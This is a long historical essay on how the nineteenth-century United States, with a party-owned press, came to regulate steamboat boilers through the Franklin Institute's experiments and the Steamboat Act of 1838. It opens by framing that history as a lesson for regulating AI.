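# Can a society without a shared media reality agree to regulate a dangerous technology? Steamboats, boilers, medicines and AI

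## The question and the nineteenth-century press

The Steamboat Act of 1852 set United States federal standards for the boilers of passenger steamboats and the engineers who ran them, and appointed inspectors to enforce them. The House of Representatives passed it that August by a large majority that crossed party lines, even though most newspapers belonged to one party or the other and their editors routinely called the other side liars. Understanding how people who disagreed about so much came to accept a single detailed rule could help governments now deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI). Many people worry that a public without a common source of news cannot settle such a question.

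A society has a *shared media reality* when most of its citizens get roughly the same reports of events from sources they roughly trust. People can get the same reports without trusting the same sources. For example, two neighbours may read the same account of a fire in different newspapers, each distrusting the other's paper.

A public can agree on values, facts or rules. Whether the federal government ought to interfere in private business is a question of values. How many people died when a boiler burst, and why it burst, are questions of fact. A rule is a measure such as "every boiler must pass a pressure test before the boat may carry passengers". People agree on a rule when they accept the same measure, whatever their reasons or other beliefs. A merchant who wants his cotton to arrive and a congressman who distrusts federal power but goes home by river can both support the boiler test.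 The worry about AI assumes that people without shared news will not share facts, and that people who do not share facts will not agree on a rule, but either assumption might be wrong.

Boiler tests and engineers' licences are examples of *technical safety regulation*, which means rules for how people build, test or operate a machine or product, backed by inspection or a licence. Four tests show whether a country has managed it: whether a law passed, whether its content followed the best technical knowledge of the day, whether anyone enforced it, and whether harm fell afterwards. A legislature can pass a law that requires the wrong thing, or one that requires the right thing but that nobody enforces. Harm is hard to measure because traffic grows. If twice as many people travel and twice as many die, each journey is as dangerous as before, so historians prefer to count accidents per *person-mile*,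 one person carried one mile.

### Newspapers that belonged to parties

The evidence on trust largely supports the picture of a divided public. For much of the nineteenth century, the typical American newspaper was part of the *party press*, meaning that a political party financed it or its editor openly took a party's side. The earliest figure in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) comes from the 1850 census, when about 85 percent of papers had a party affiliation.

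Much of the reason was money. Income from advertisers and subscribers was unreliable, and government work made up the shortfall. The party that won an election gave friendly editors contracts to print laws and debates, as well as jobs as local postmasters. According to We're History's *A Vast Political Corporation*, the Post Office paid the Washington *Globe*, President Andrew Jackson's newspaper, more than $2,500 in 1830, over half of the public money that got the paper started. Thurlow Weed ran the *Albany Evening Journal* for the Whigs, the party that opposed Jackson's Democrats, and used it to back William Seward for governor of New York in 1838.

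Amos Kendall's career shows how closely press, party and post office were connected. According to the USPS historian's profile *Amos Kendall*, he edited a Kentucky newspaper before joining Jackson's inner circle and becoming postmaster general in 1835. He resigned in May 1840 to edit a campaign paper for Jackson's successor, Martin Van Buren. Before leaving, he used his official free-postage privilege to urge 13,000 postmasters to subscribe.

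This press was large and growing. The American Antiquarian Society's *The Early Nineteenth-Century Newspaper Boom* gives 1,631 newspapers for 1840 and 2,526 for 1850. The number of dailies rose from 138 to 254 over the decade. The Census Bureau puts their combined circulation in 1850 at 758,000, or one copy for every thirty people. By 1860 there were 387 dailies selling 1,478,000 copies, and by 1870 there were 574 selling 2,602,000. Most people read a weekly. Dill (1928), in *Growth of Newspapers in the United States*, counts 1,902 weeklies in 1850 and a total output for the year of about 426 million copies, or about eighteen per inhabitant.

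Gentzkow and colleagues compiled figures for party shares by decade from newspaper directories. The figures begin in 1870 and cover daily papers in the larger cities, 152 of them in all.

| Year | Republican dailies (%) | Democratic dailies (%) | Independent dailies (%) | Independents' share of circulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 52.7 | 36.0 | 11.4 | 26.3 |
| 1880 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 53.4 |
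| 1890 | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.5 | 51.3 |
| 1900 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 33.7 | 42.4 |
| 1910 | 33.2 | 21.6 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| 1920 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 61.8 | 72.8 |

"Independent" is used broadly here and includes papers that called themselves independent-Republican or independent-Democrat. Without them, the independents' share in 1920 falls to 40 percent of dailies. Historians also disagree about when newspapers broke with the parties. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of US Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* cites one who finds independent journalism well established by the mid-1880s and another who dates the break to 1896. Both dates are decades after 1852, when a reader's newspaper was almost certainly a party's.

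Party ownership changed what got into print. In 1872 the *New York Sun*, an independent paper, revealed that a railway construction company called Crédit Mobilier had been bribing congressmen, many of them Republicans. Gentzkow and colleagues found that many Republican editors at first left the story out, then attacked the people who had told it. The *Albany Evening Journal*, Weed's old paper and by then Republican, called the affair a libel "invented by knaves" and spread by fools. Such language was ordinary. In a sample made up mostly of small-town papers, the word "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s, and a thirtieth as often by the 1920s.

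A curious reader could still find the other side's version fairly easily, at least in town. Horace Greeley, editor of the *New York Tribune*, told a House of Commons committee in 1851 that a county of 20,000 people or more in the free states usually had two papers, one for each party. In 1870, roughly two-thirds of the large cities with daily papers had both a Republican and a Democratic one. In somewhat more than a quarter, all the dailies had the same political affiliation.

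### The mails of 1835

Americans in different states did not receive the same printed matter about slavery. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, a Northern campaign for immediate abolition, posted pamphlets and periodicals to prominent white Southerners. A steamboat, the *Columbia*, brought a batch to Charleston, South Carolina, where a mob burned the mailings in front of a crowd of 2,000. The historian Richard John, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political*, estimates that the crowd was about a seventh of the city's white population. Alfred Huger, the Charleston postmaster, refused to deliver the mailings. The New York postmaster also refused to handle them, saying he was bound by South Carolina's laws. Kendall, the new head of the Post Office, admitted that he had no legal authority to exclude the pamphlets, but he would not order their delivery. He wrote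 that officials owed "an obligation to the laws but a higher one to the communities".

Jackson then asked Congress to ban "incendiary publications" from the Southern mails under severe penalties. The documents that Gillman, Graber and Whittington collect in *The Post-Office Controversy* show that opposition to his plan came from both North and South. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, slavery's leading defender, opposed the president's bill. His committee reasoned that if Congress could decide which papers were incendiary, it could also decide which were not, and force the slave states to accept them. Calhoun wanted a law to punish any postmaster who knowingly mailed printed matter to a state that forbade it. Representative Hiland Hall of Vermont objected to both plans as censorship. He argued that once Congress enforced one state's list of banned opinions, it would have to enforce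 every state's, and one state might ban Catholic doctrine and another Protestant.

Congress left the matter unsettled. The Post Office Act of 1836 barred postmasters from "unlawfully" refusing to deliver mail but did not define an unlawful refusal, and many later postmasters general read the act as forbidding delivery wherever a state had banned the material. Under a gag rule, the House set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them from 1836 to 1844. *To be 'Read by the Whole People'* (Brooke, 2002) describes how former president John Quincy Adams, then a congressman, hoped that newspapers would carry the gag-rule debate to the whole country but feared that party editors would not print it.

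Brooke also compared county records of newspapers with the returns of the 1840 and 1844 elections. Turnout was higher in the South, where print was scarcer, than in New England, the region best supplied with it. Brooke takes this as a sign that many Americans still learned their politics from speeches, and argues that it is hard to write of a single national political system in those years.

Millions of people were outside that system. The USGenWeb Census Project's *1850 Census Facts* lists 20.0 million free and 3.2 million enslaved people in a population of 23.2 million, so about one person in seven had no lawful voice. Most free Black Americans could not vote, and no woman could. Enslaved people worked on the steamboats and died in the explosions, but the public that "agreed" in 1852 did not include them. Agreement is easier to reach when a country shuts out some of the people with the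 most to say, so the steamboat law is a weaker guide to what a wider electorate could agree on.

### Scissors, exchanges and the wire

The Post Office let Southern postmasters block abolitionist mail, but it also subsidized the national exchange of news. Jamison quotes the clause of the Post Office Act of 1792 that let every newspaper printer send one copy to every other newspaper printer in the country free of postage. Editors relied on these *exchange papers*, cutting out whatever they liked and reprinting it in their own columns. Larger papers employed an exchange editor solely for this work. In 1856, a new editor at the *Houma Ceres* in Louisiana told his readers that the scissors would be his "principal assistant", since a good selection was better than a bad editorial.

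The Viral Texts project at Northeastern University measures some of this traffic by using software to find passages that appear in more than one scanned newspaper. Its pre-1861 collection holds 41,829 issues and 1.6 billion words, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Methods for Uncovering Reprinted Texts in Antebellum Newspapers* (2015). *Reprinting, Circulation, and the Network Author in Antebellum Newspapers* (Cordell 2015) reports that the software found about 40,000 reprinted texts there. Most appeared only two or three times, but a sizeable minority appeared in twenty or more papers, typically scattered from New England to South Carolina and Nebraska. The true numbers are higher because the collection has gaps, and Cordell found many more copies of the most popular pieces when he searched other archives.

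This shows that a text could spread across the whole country and across party lines, but it is weaker evidence about political news. The most reprinted item was a religious meditation on mortality, with at least fifty printings, and the second was a recipe for starching linen. Lists, recipes, trivia and scientific snippets made up a fifth to a quarter of the hundred most reprinted items. Editors reprinted inoffensive material most freely, but a partisan editor could keep out an account of a tariff debate, as Adams feared.

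The electric telegraph gave newspapers a faster way to get news in the 1840s. Samuel Morse opened his line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and Kendall, out of office, went into business with him to build more. Later in the decade, several New York papers formed the Associated Press to split the cost of telegraphed news. Because a single dispatch had to suit subscribers of both parties, its writer had a commercial reason to leave out the abuse. But the service was still new when Congress took up the steamboat bill. Storybench's *How newspaper stories went viral in the 19th century* treats 1836 to 1860 as a period before wire services had really taken hold, and most country weeklies still relied on clipping stories from other papers.

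### How a boiler bursts

A steamboat boiler was an iron cylinder, partly filled with water, that lay on its side over a furnace. When water boils, the steam expands to more than a thousand times the water's volume if nothing confines it. In a closed boiler it pushes on the walls instead. The engineer let some of the steam into the engine, where it drove a piston that turned the paddle wheel.

Early boats in the East mostly used low-pressure engines. These cooled the used steam back into water, leaving a partial vacuum that helped to move the piston, so the boiler did not have to be very strong. The *western rivers* (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) were shallow and full of sunken trees, so boats there needed to be light. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) credits Captain Henry Shreve's *Washington* of 1816 with the pattern that western builders copied, a flat hull with a lighter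 engine. The high-pressure engine that became standard there had no cooling apparatus and blew its used steam into the air. It made up the lost power by running at several times the pressure.

The strain on the iron is easy to work out. For a thin-walled cylinder, the pull on the metal around its circumference is

pull = pressure × radius ÷ thickness of the wall.

In a boiler 40 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick and steam at 100 pounds per square inch, the pull on every square inch of iron is 100 × 20 ÷ 0.25, or 8,000 pounds. Good plate could bear several times that when it was cold and sound. But the riveted seams were weaker, and rust or bad rolling could leave a thin place that nobody saw. An engineer in a hurry could also hang extra weight on the safety valve, the weighted lid that was supposed to let steam out before the pressure climbed too high.

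Low water was a subtler danger. The water in a boiler carries heat away from the iron, so the iron stays not much hotter than the water. If the level dropped, the fire could heat the exposed iron until it glowed red and lost most of its strength, even though the pressure had not risen. On many boats the engine drove the pump that refilled the boilers, so when the boat stopped at a landing, the pump stopped too while the fires kept burning. Passengers crowding to one rail could also tilt the boat and drain water from the boilers on the high side.

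Under 100 pounds of pressure, water boils at nearly 340 degrees Fahrenheit instead of the usual 212. When a boiler's shell splits and the pressure vanishes, roughly an eighth of the water flashes into steam almost at once. The expanding steam threw boilers through the decks of neighbouring boats.

### One explosion, two parties' papers

On April 25, 1838, the *Moselle*, reputedly the fastest boat on the river, was leaving Cincinnati. A rival had lately come close to matching her speed, and her captain, Perrin, wanted to show off. Onlookers noticed unusually high steam, and one man got off in protest. Then all four boilers exploded at once. White takes the story from a directory of steamboat disasters that James Lloyd published in 1856, which counted eighty-one dead and more than a hundred hurt. White warns that the book gives no sources and seems sensationalised in places, so its account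 of a man driven through the roof of a house deserves some doubt, but the outline is secure enough. The next day the mayor held a meeting that denounced careless operators and called on Congress to act.

In Cincinnati, Charles Hammond's *Gazette* was Whig and Moses Dawson's *Advertiser* was Democratic, and the two men had fought over Jackson for years. Neither could have kept the wreck of the *Moselle* out of the news, as Republican editors later tried to do with Crédit Mobilier, because thousands of their readers had run to the riverbank to help. Neither had much reason to try, since the boat did not belong to a party and the dead included nobody whose disgrace would cost votes. Copies of both papers then went free of charge to editors across the country, and an editor of either party could reprint the other side's account without hurting his own side.

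That last step is an inference from how the exchanges worked. Cordell's software looked for repeated text on any topic, so its totals don't show how often Whig and Democratic papers ran the same report of an explosion. Still, the inference fits what drove partisan coverage elsewhere, because editors suppressed or twisted news that hurt their own side, and a boiler explosion hurt neither party.

The parties could differ over the remedy. White writes that calls for regulation met stiff opposition from Jacksonian ideals, chiefly a distrust of federal power over private business. Wide reporting of explosions did not produce a law by itself either. A bill to regulate steamboats died in the House in 1825, and newspapers gave it little notice. White attributes the later success of regulation "solely" to Americans' fear of sudden, random death, and says their view of government had hardly changed.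 "Solely" seems too strong, since fear alone does not tell a legislator what to write into a bill. But if White is even partly right, people agreed on a rule here without first agreeing on values.

People did not yet agree on all the facts about boiler explosions. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf while Captain Thomas Haldeman watched from the boat he commanded nearby. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) reproduces his account. Two of the four boilers exploded and threw another into the ladies' cabin of a different steamer. Haldeman wrote that a boy had come aboard the *Knoxville* that same day selling a pamphlet on explosions by the Pittsburgh inventor Cadwallader Evans, and the engineer had sent him away, saying that he understood his business and had no use for such books. Haldeman blamed such engineers for the deaths and wanted Congress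 to require Evans's safety device on every boat. Many working engineers thought they knew boilers better than any inventor or professor, and the public could not learn who was right from reprinted news of another wreck.

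## The Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, 1830–1837

In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor and killed thirteen people. The House of Representatives considered refusing papers to any boat that ran at high pressure, but its members knew almost nothing about boilers and the session was nearly over, so the proposal lapsed. The committee that handled it issued recommendations, which Bernhardt found it had copied word for word from a British parliamentary report of 1817.

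The next attempt followed a worse accident on February 24, 1830, when a boiler burst on the *Helen McGregor* as it was about to leave the Memphis waterfront. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, put the dead at about sixty, while Bernhardt gives forty. Death tolls from this period often disagree because they rest largely on newspaper accounts, and those for the *Moselle* range from 81 to 151. Political scientists call a disaster like this a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible accident that puts a known problem at the top of the political agenda. The House told Samuel Ingham, President Jackson's Treasury secretary, to find out how to prevent such explosions.

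Ingham hired two investigators, one for the Atlantic coast and one for the Mississippi Valley. Steamboat owners and officers turned them away, saying that explosions were none of the government's business.

### Fifteen hundred dollars from the Treasury

Manufacturers and mechanics in Philadelphia were already looking into the same problem. In 1824 Samuel Merrick, who ran a fire-engine factory, and the chemist William Keating had founded the Franklin Institute to apply science to the mechanical trades. In 1827 it offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. In May 1830 Keating persuaded the managers to set up a committee on explosions. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the founders of the inquiry wanted the work done by a public body known well enough "to place their motives beyond suspicion". But the Institute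 had just exhausted its donors' generosity on water-power experiments and could afford only a questionnaire.

In late August Ingham read about the inquiry in a newspaper and wrote that he had money to spend. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy (physics) and chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania, listed experiments and estimated that they would cost about $1,500. Ingham agreed to fund them. Historians often call this the first federal grant for scientific research.

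An *expert body* is an organisation whose findings on a technical question lawmakers or inspectors use. The Institute's committee of seventeen suited that role. Its members included professors, an iron manufacturer, the engineer of the city waterworks, the machinist and later locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin, and James Rush, who had managed the engine works of Oliver Evans, the American pioneer of the high-pressure engine. Bache, still in his mid-twenties, ran the experiments. He was Benjamin Franklin's great-grandson, and his uncle George Dallas later became a Democratic vice president, though Bernhardt describes Bache's ideas about science and moral improvement as Whiggish. Either party would have found it hard to dismiss the committee as a tool of the other, and a Democratic administration was paying for it.

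### Four explanations and two small boilers

Most of the theories about explosions concerned the *flues*, the iron tubes that carried hot gases from the fire through the water inside the boiler. Nearly everyone agreed that low water, which left the flues bare and red-hot, was dangerous, but they disagreed about why.

Bache's group built two experimental boilers. One was a glass cylinder fourteen inches long and eight inches across, with brass ends, so that the experimenters could watch the water. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Thermometers measured the temperature of both the steam and the water. These boilers worked well for studying steam but were too small to be good for studying strength. The stress in a boiler's wall is the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. At 100 pounds of pressure, a 12-inch boiler with quarter-inch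 iron therefore carries 100 × 6 ÷ 0.25, or 2,400 pounds on each square inch of metal. That is less than a third of the stress in a 40-inch boiler with the same wall thickness and pressure. The committee therefore set up larger boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia.

**Hydrogen.** Witnesses sometimes reported a blue flame just before an explosion, and many people concluded that the water had split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then caught fire. Red-hot iron does strip the oxygen from steam and leave hydrogen, but the iron keeps the oxygen, so the hydrogen has nothing to burn with. According to the historian John Burke, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, the committee's tests proved that water did not break down into explosive gases inside a boiler.

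**Water flashing into steam.** Another popular theory held that steam above bare flues became so hot that any water thrown into it instantly turned to steam, at a pressure no boiler could hold. When the experimenters injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water.

This is because the pressure of steam in a closed vessel is roughly proportional to the amount of steam multiplied by its absolute temperature (degrees Fahrenheit plus 460). A pound of steam at 840 degrees is about 500 degrees hotter than it needs to be at 100 pounds of pressure. Cooling by those 500 degrees releases only enough heat to evaporate about a fifth of a pound of water. The vessel then holds 1.2 times as much steam, but the absolute temperature has fallen from 1,300 to 800, so the pressure is about three-quarters of what it was.

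A boiler's iron, however, stores far more heat than its steam does. Walter Johnson, the committee's principal chemist, plunged red-hot pieces of iron into water and found by weighing that about nine pounds of iron produced one pound of steam. Modern figures agree. Nine pounds of iron cooling by 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit release about 1,100 British thermal units, and a pound of boiling water needs about 970 to evaporate.

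Johnson applied this to a boat that had tipped to one side at a landing and then righted itself, sending water back over red-hot flues. He calculated that the pressure in a typical boiler could reach 906 pounds per square inch, when even the boats of the 1850s seldom ran much above 200. His figure is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that the iron gives up its heat at once, and water on very hot metal sits on a film of vapour that slows the boiling. The committee had therefore shown that overheated steam could not cause a flash but that overheated iron perhaps could, a difference later readers often missed.

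Some people blamed lightning, usually as the spark that ignited hydrogen in the boiler. That explanation failed along with the hydrogen theory. Storms also cannot explain the timing of the explosions, though low water and blocked steam can. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that 19 of 23 explosions on British steam vessels had happened while the boat was stopping or at the instant its engines started.

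**Gradual overpressure.** Western steamboat men believed that a boiler exploded only when the pressure rose suddenly. In the quarry, the experimenters fed steam into a boiler little by little until it burst, and the slow rise proved as destructive as a quick one. This was awkward for crews because it meant that an engineer who hung too much weight on a safety valve could blow up a boiler with plenty of water in it, and that the explosion could be explained without a mysterious gas.

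### Gauges, melting plates and the strength of iron

An engineer used *gauge cocks*, usually three small taps set one above another in the boiler, to check whether water covered the flues. He opened each in turn to see whether water or steam came out. The committee found that the taps did not show the true level. Hot water under pressure turns partly to steam as it leaves the tap, and foam can rise to a tap well above the real surface. The Senate committee later put the error at four to six inches. Bernhardt notes that in a western boiler the water normally stood only about an inch above the flues, so an engineer could test his taps honestly and still be heating flues with no water over them.

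A glass tube fixed to the boiler worked much better, as long as the crew kept sediment out of it, according to a page of Burke's history copied into *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a discussion on a mariners' forum. But the glass of the time clouded in steam, and Langlois and colleagues date a workable tube to about 1850.

Bache was more interested in temperature than in water levels. He distrusted the ordinary safety valve, which responds only to pressure. James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, had argued that if an engineer opened the valve while the flues were bare, the pressure would drop suddenly and the water would foam up over the hot iron. Bache agreed, and warned that opening it by hand "may be the very means of producing an explosion".

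An alternative was the plate of *fusible alloy*, a metal mixed to melt at a chosen temperature, which French law had required on boilers since 1823. When the boiler grew too hot, the plate melted and let the steam out through a hole. But a riverboat that lost all its steam could drift onto the rocks. In 1831 Bache designed a system with the plate beneath a safety valve that was normally locked open. When the plate melted, the captain could unlock the valve and close it, keeping enough steam to reach a landing.

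The experimenters then found a fault in the plates themselves. Most mixtures of lead and tin do not melt all at once. Part of the metal turns liquid while the rest is still solid, and the experiments showed that steam pressure could squeeze the liquid out. The metal left behind melted at a higher temperature than the law intended, so an old plate might not melt in time. To prevent this, Bache sealed the alloy inside a hollow metal tube, which let the heat in and kept the pressure out. Cadwallader Evans, the Pittsburgh inventor whose pamphlet the *Knoxville*'s engineer had refused, later built his safety guard on the same principle.

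Bernhardt argues that this device was the real aim of the programme almost from the start, and that historians have been wrong to see the experiments as a broad search for causes. The sequence of Bache's designs supports him. But the validity of the hydrogen and slow-bursting tests did not depend on anyone's opinion of fusible alloy, and a steamboat owner who hated the device could still use the results.

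A separate group under Johnson measured the strength of cast iron, wrought iron, cast steel and copper at high temperatures. Johnson had no American precedent and designed his own testing machine, which the Institute still owns. The formula in the previous section gives the pull on a boiler's wall, but a builder also needs to know how much pull the iron can bear, hot or cold. Johnson's work began to provide that information. The Institute sent it to Congress in 1837, a year after the main report.

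### The 1832 House report

Before the Institute had finished its experiments, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives collected the existing evidence in *Reports and documents upon the subject of the explosions of steamboat boilers*, a 196-page volume dated May 1832. It included Johnson's tables of steam from hot iron, a French scientific report on measuring steam, and letters from engineers. In one letter, Thomas Haldeman, the captain who would watch the *Knoxville* explode twenty years later, complained that scarcely one engineer in twenty could work out the setting of a safety valve.

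The sum is short. The valve sits under a lever with a weight on its far end, and it opens when

pressure = (weight × its distance from the hinge) ÷ (area of the valve × its distance from the hinge).

A safety valve with an area of 4 square inches, placed 3 inches from the lever's hinge and held down by a 50-pound weight 24 inches from the hinge, opens at 100 pounds per square inch. Adding 25 pounds at the same spot raises that to 150. An engineer who could not do this calculation did not know how much he had raised the valve's opening pressure when he hung a spare piece of iron on the lever.

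The House committee's bill failed. It would have paid for federal inspections and forbidden boats to build up steam at a landing without enough water in the boilers.

### Who answered and who read

The Treasury also tried to gather facts from the boats through its customs officers. In 1831 Charles Kinsey, a surveyor in New York, repeatedly went to inspect one steamboat and always found the captain absent or indisposed. Owners elsewhere were similarly evasive, and many forms came back with blanks. Some people did help, and the Franklin Institute's *Explosions of Steam Boilers* lists several letters that correspondents in New Albany, Indiana, a river town, wrote to the committee in 1830. But volunteers are a poor sample, because owners with something to hide had reason to stay silent. This made the experiments on boilers in a quarry more important, since they didn't depend on owners' cooperation.

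The Institute finished its main report in 1836, and the printer produced only 500 copies, though its journal also ran the text in instalments. That was enough for about half the country's registered steamboats, which the Senate committee estimated at about 1,000 in 1840.

Engineers who did encounter the professors' views often rejected them. In 1838 three experts, two of them professors, concluded that a set of boilers had burst from a gradual rise in steam pressure while they held enough water. Charles Hinman, a practical engineer, replied that the boilers had been short of water, and that foaming had misled the man on duty. He promised to "carefully avoid the tide of theory entirely" and rely on practical knowledge. The Institute's own work on gauge cocks supported his explanation, just as the quarry test supported the professors'. The physical facts behind the two explanations were compatible,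 though the two sides disagreed about the cause of this wreck.

The findings were useful to people who disagreed about federal regulation. William Redfield, an agent for steamboat lines, thought regulation would do more harm than good because owners would feel less responsible. He believed the way to prevent explosions was to have stronger boilers and better engineers. Johnson's measurements of iron could help someone like Redfield build a safer boat without a law, or help an inspector decide whether to condemn one.

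In 1848 Edmund Burke, the commissioner of patents, prepared another report on boiler explosions, with long extracts from the Institute's work. The government issued it in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies, twenty times as many as the original. Langlois and colleagues call that year arguably a watershed in popular understanding. This looks optimistic given the response to the explosion of the *Redstone* on the Ohio in April 1852. Her captain said that the water must have been too low. Thomas Bakewell, in *Explosion of the Steamer Redstone*, replied that no facts supported this, and blamed steam that had kept building up while the engine was stuck. He attributed the captain's opinion to a "prevailing idea" that a boiler with plenty of water cannot burst, which the quarry test had disproved some sixteen years before. People had also blamed low water and hydrogen for the *Moselle* explosion. Bakewell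 had examined a piece of her boilers and found that lead joints directly over the fire had not melted, so water must have covered the flues, or nearly covered them.

### From the laboratory to the statute book

The Institute's general report recommended that the government inspect and certify boilers, set minimum standards for equipment and crews, and punish those who broke the rules. The House did not act on it for two years. Invention & Technology describes Daniel Webster, a Whig senator, repeating with dismay a colleague's view that the government should attend to its own business and let the people attend to theirs. The House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded. The Steamboat Act of 1838 adopted inspection but did not require the *hydrostatic test*, in which an inspector fills a boiler with water and raises the pressure above its working level, so that a weak boiler fails without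 exploding.

Experts had supplied the facts and a draft of the remedy, and a disaster persuaded enough legislators to vote for regulation. The Senate committee's report of 1840 is the best evidence on how widely the experts had to be believed. The committee blamed a large share of western explosions on foam rising into overheated steam and turning "instantly" to vapour, a process the Institute had ruled out in 1836. Yet Bache could have accepted nearly all of its recommendations: a hydrostatic test at three times the working pressure, a second safety valve that the engineer could not weigh down, a better water gauge, a hand pump for use when the engine's pump failed, and examinations for engineers.

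The senators could be wrong about the cause of explosions and still choose the right precautions, because several theories led to the same ones. People who feared hydrogen, flash steam or softened iron would all want to keep the flues from turning red-hot and the pump working at landings. Anyone who believed in gradual overpressure would want strong iron and a reliable valve, and the others had no reason to object. The average voter or engineer did not have to understand the physics, as long as a few officials and committee members took the Institute seriously enough to borrow from it.

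This had a limit, because the theories sometimes called for opposite actions. The 1838 Act required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. That was sensible if explosions came only from too much steam, but if Renwick and Bache were right about bare flues, it could set off the explosion it was meant to prevent. The Senate committee complained in 1840 that the law had done nothing to make crews keep pumping water in at the same time.

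## The Steamboat Act of 1838 and why it failed

Several states tried to make steamboats safer before Congress did. Alabama passed the first law in 1826, followed by Louisiana in 1834 and Kentucky in 1837. *Invention & Technology* also lists Indiana, Illinois and Wisconsin. Some cities acted too. According to Voulgaris in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, Charleston ordered steamboat inspections after the steam packet *Home* sank off Cape Hatteras in 1837 with 95 passengers.

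Some of these laws contained little of substance. Louisiana's was the most thorough, but it could not govern most of the boats that used its ports. A night collision on the Mississippi in March 1845 showed why. The *Talma*, bound upriver from New Orleans, struck the *Yorktown*, which was coming down from Cincinnati, and cut a hole in her hull as large as a flour barrel. When the *Yorktown*'s owners sued, the *Talma*'s owners argued that the claim was barred by the Louisiana law, which required a boat going downstream at night to shut off her steam, ring her bell and float whenever an ascending boat came within a mile.

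Justice John McLean, hearing *Halderman et al. v. Beckwith et al.* in the federal circuit court in Ohio in 1847, told the jury that Louisiana could regulate only boats that stayed within its borders. A boat travelling from Pittsburgh to New Orleans passed through ten states. Each state's authority ran to the middle of the river, so a pilot could move from one state's rules to another's by crossing the midline. Captains had already concluded that Louisiana's law did not bind them, and McLean remarked that they uniformly said they had disregarded it.

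McLean also noted that the House committee that drafted the federal Act of 1838 copied parts of the Louisiana law. Agreement in one river state was not enough, because only Congress could make the rules binding on the boats that mattered.

### Two Democratic presidents ask for a law

Langlois and colleagues found that early supporters of federal regulation tended to be Whigs and opponents tended to be Democrats, who appealed to property rights. Yet two Democratic presidents asked Congress for a steamboat law, Jackson in his annual message of 1833 and Van Buren in 1837.

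Jackson's wording helps explain this. He attributed the accidents largely to "criminal negligence" by the crews and asked for "precautionary and penal legislation". A politician who distrusted federal interference in business could still want to punish careless captains, because that did not require officials to tell owners how to build their boats. Langlois and colleagues note that Democrats generally preferred remedies that applied after an accident and needed no government agency. Legislators also had a personal interest in safer travel. Voulgaris counts three congressmen and one senator among those killed by steamboat explosions between 1831 and 1838.

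Historians disagree about how much constitutional doubts hindered steamboat regulation. John Burke argued that Congress had to overcome serious doubts about its power to regulate private business. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, finds the evidence for this weak. The House committee of 1832 began its report by doubting that Congress could decide how boats should be built, but it soon moved on and proposed a demanding bill. The bill would have required a licence for every steamboat and a hydrostatic test of every boiler at least once every three months, at three times its permitted pressure. By 1838 constitutional objections were absent from the debates.

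If Mashaw is right, the parties were mainly arguing about how much regulation was wise. That kind of dispute is easier to settle than one about whether Congress may act at all, because the parties can compromise on how strong to make the measure.

### The *Moselle* and the House

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, at Van Buren's urging. Steamboat owners on the Delaware River petitioned Congress against it in a memorial catalogued by the Texas A&M University Libraries, and the House did not act on the bill. Explosions were by then so common that newspapers gave little space to smaller ones. White found that on April 10 the *Southern Argus* gave five lines, under the heading "Another Explosion", to an accident that scalded fourteen people.

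On April 21 the *Oronoko* anchored off Princeton, Mississippi, to pick up passengers. According to *Explosion of the Oronoko, April 1838*, one of its flues collapsed less than five minutes after the engine stopped, while emigrants were still asleep on the crowded lower deck. The Senate Committee on Commerce later put the death toll at 130.

On the same day, the Cincinnati Chronicle's *Steam Boat Moselle* praised the boat that would explode next. According to the article, she had come from St. Louis in 72 hours, the fastest run on the western waters its writer had ever seen reported, and had covered the 110 miles from Portsmouth in 7 hours and 35 minutes, or about 14.5 miles an hour. The article called her captain, Perrin, a gentleman "well calculated to give satisfaction". The boat was three weeks old, if Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster* is right that builders finished her on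 March 31.

Four days later Perrin took the *Moselle* about a mile and a half upstream to pick up emigrants from a lumber raft, and kept the steam up throughout the stop. Howe wrote in *Steamboat Moselle Explosion* that Perrin hoped to show off the boat's speed and overtake another boat. According to OhioPix's *Explosion of the Moselle*, the boat had about 266 passengers, most of them German or Irish emigrants, and a crowd had gathered to watch.

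Newspapers and officials never agreed on how many people died when the boat's boilers burst. Lloyd's directory gives the lowest figure, 81. The Senate committee gave 120, Voulgaris gives 136, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. The Spectator, a London weekly, reported on May 26 that about 200 people had died. Invention & Technology reports more than 300 people on board and 117 survivors, which would mean over 180 dead.

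One reason is that nobody had a full list of passengers. On April 30 the Cincinnati Daily Gazette, Hammond's Whig paper, wrote that several people known to have been aboard had never registered. It also described a man's head found at the wreck. Someone recognised the face as that of a naval officer who had been in uniform on the boat from Wheeling to Cincinnati, but had never learned his name. The Gazette printed the description so the officer's friends might come forward.

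The highest toll is about two and a half times the lowest, but members of Congress did not have to settle the number before they voted. They had more reason to care about the cause, on which the accounts were closer. Both the Spectator and Howe blamed the captain's misconduct in holding in his steam. Jackson had given the same explanation five years earlier, and for readers who accepted it, it was a reason to punish crews. But it was incomplete, since a stronger boiler or a valve that the crew could not hold shut might have saved the boat whatever the captain wanted.

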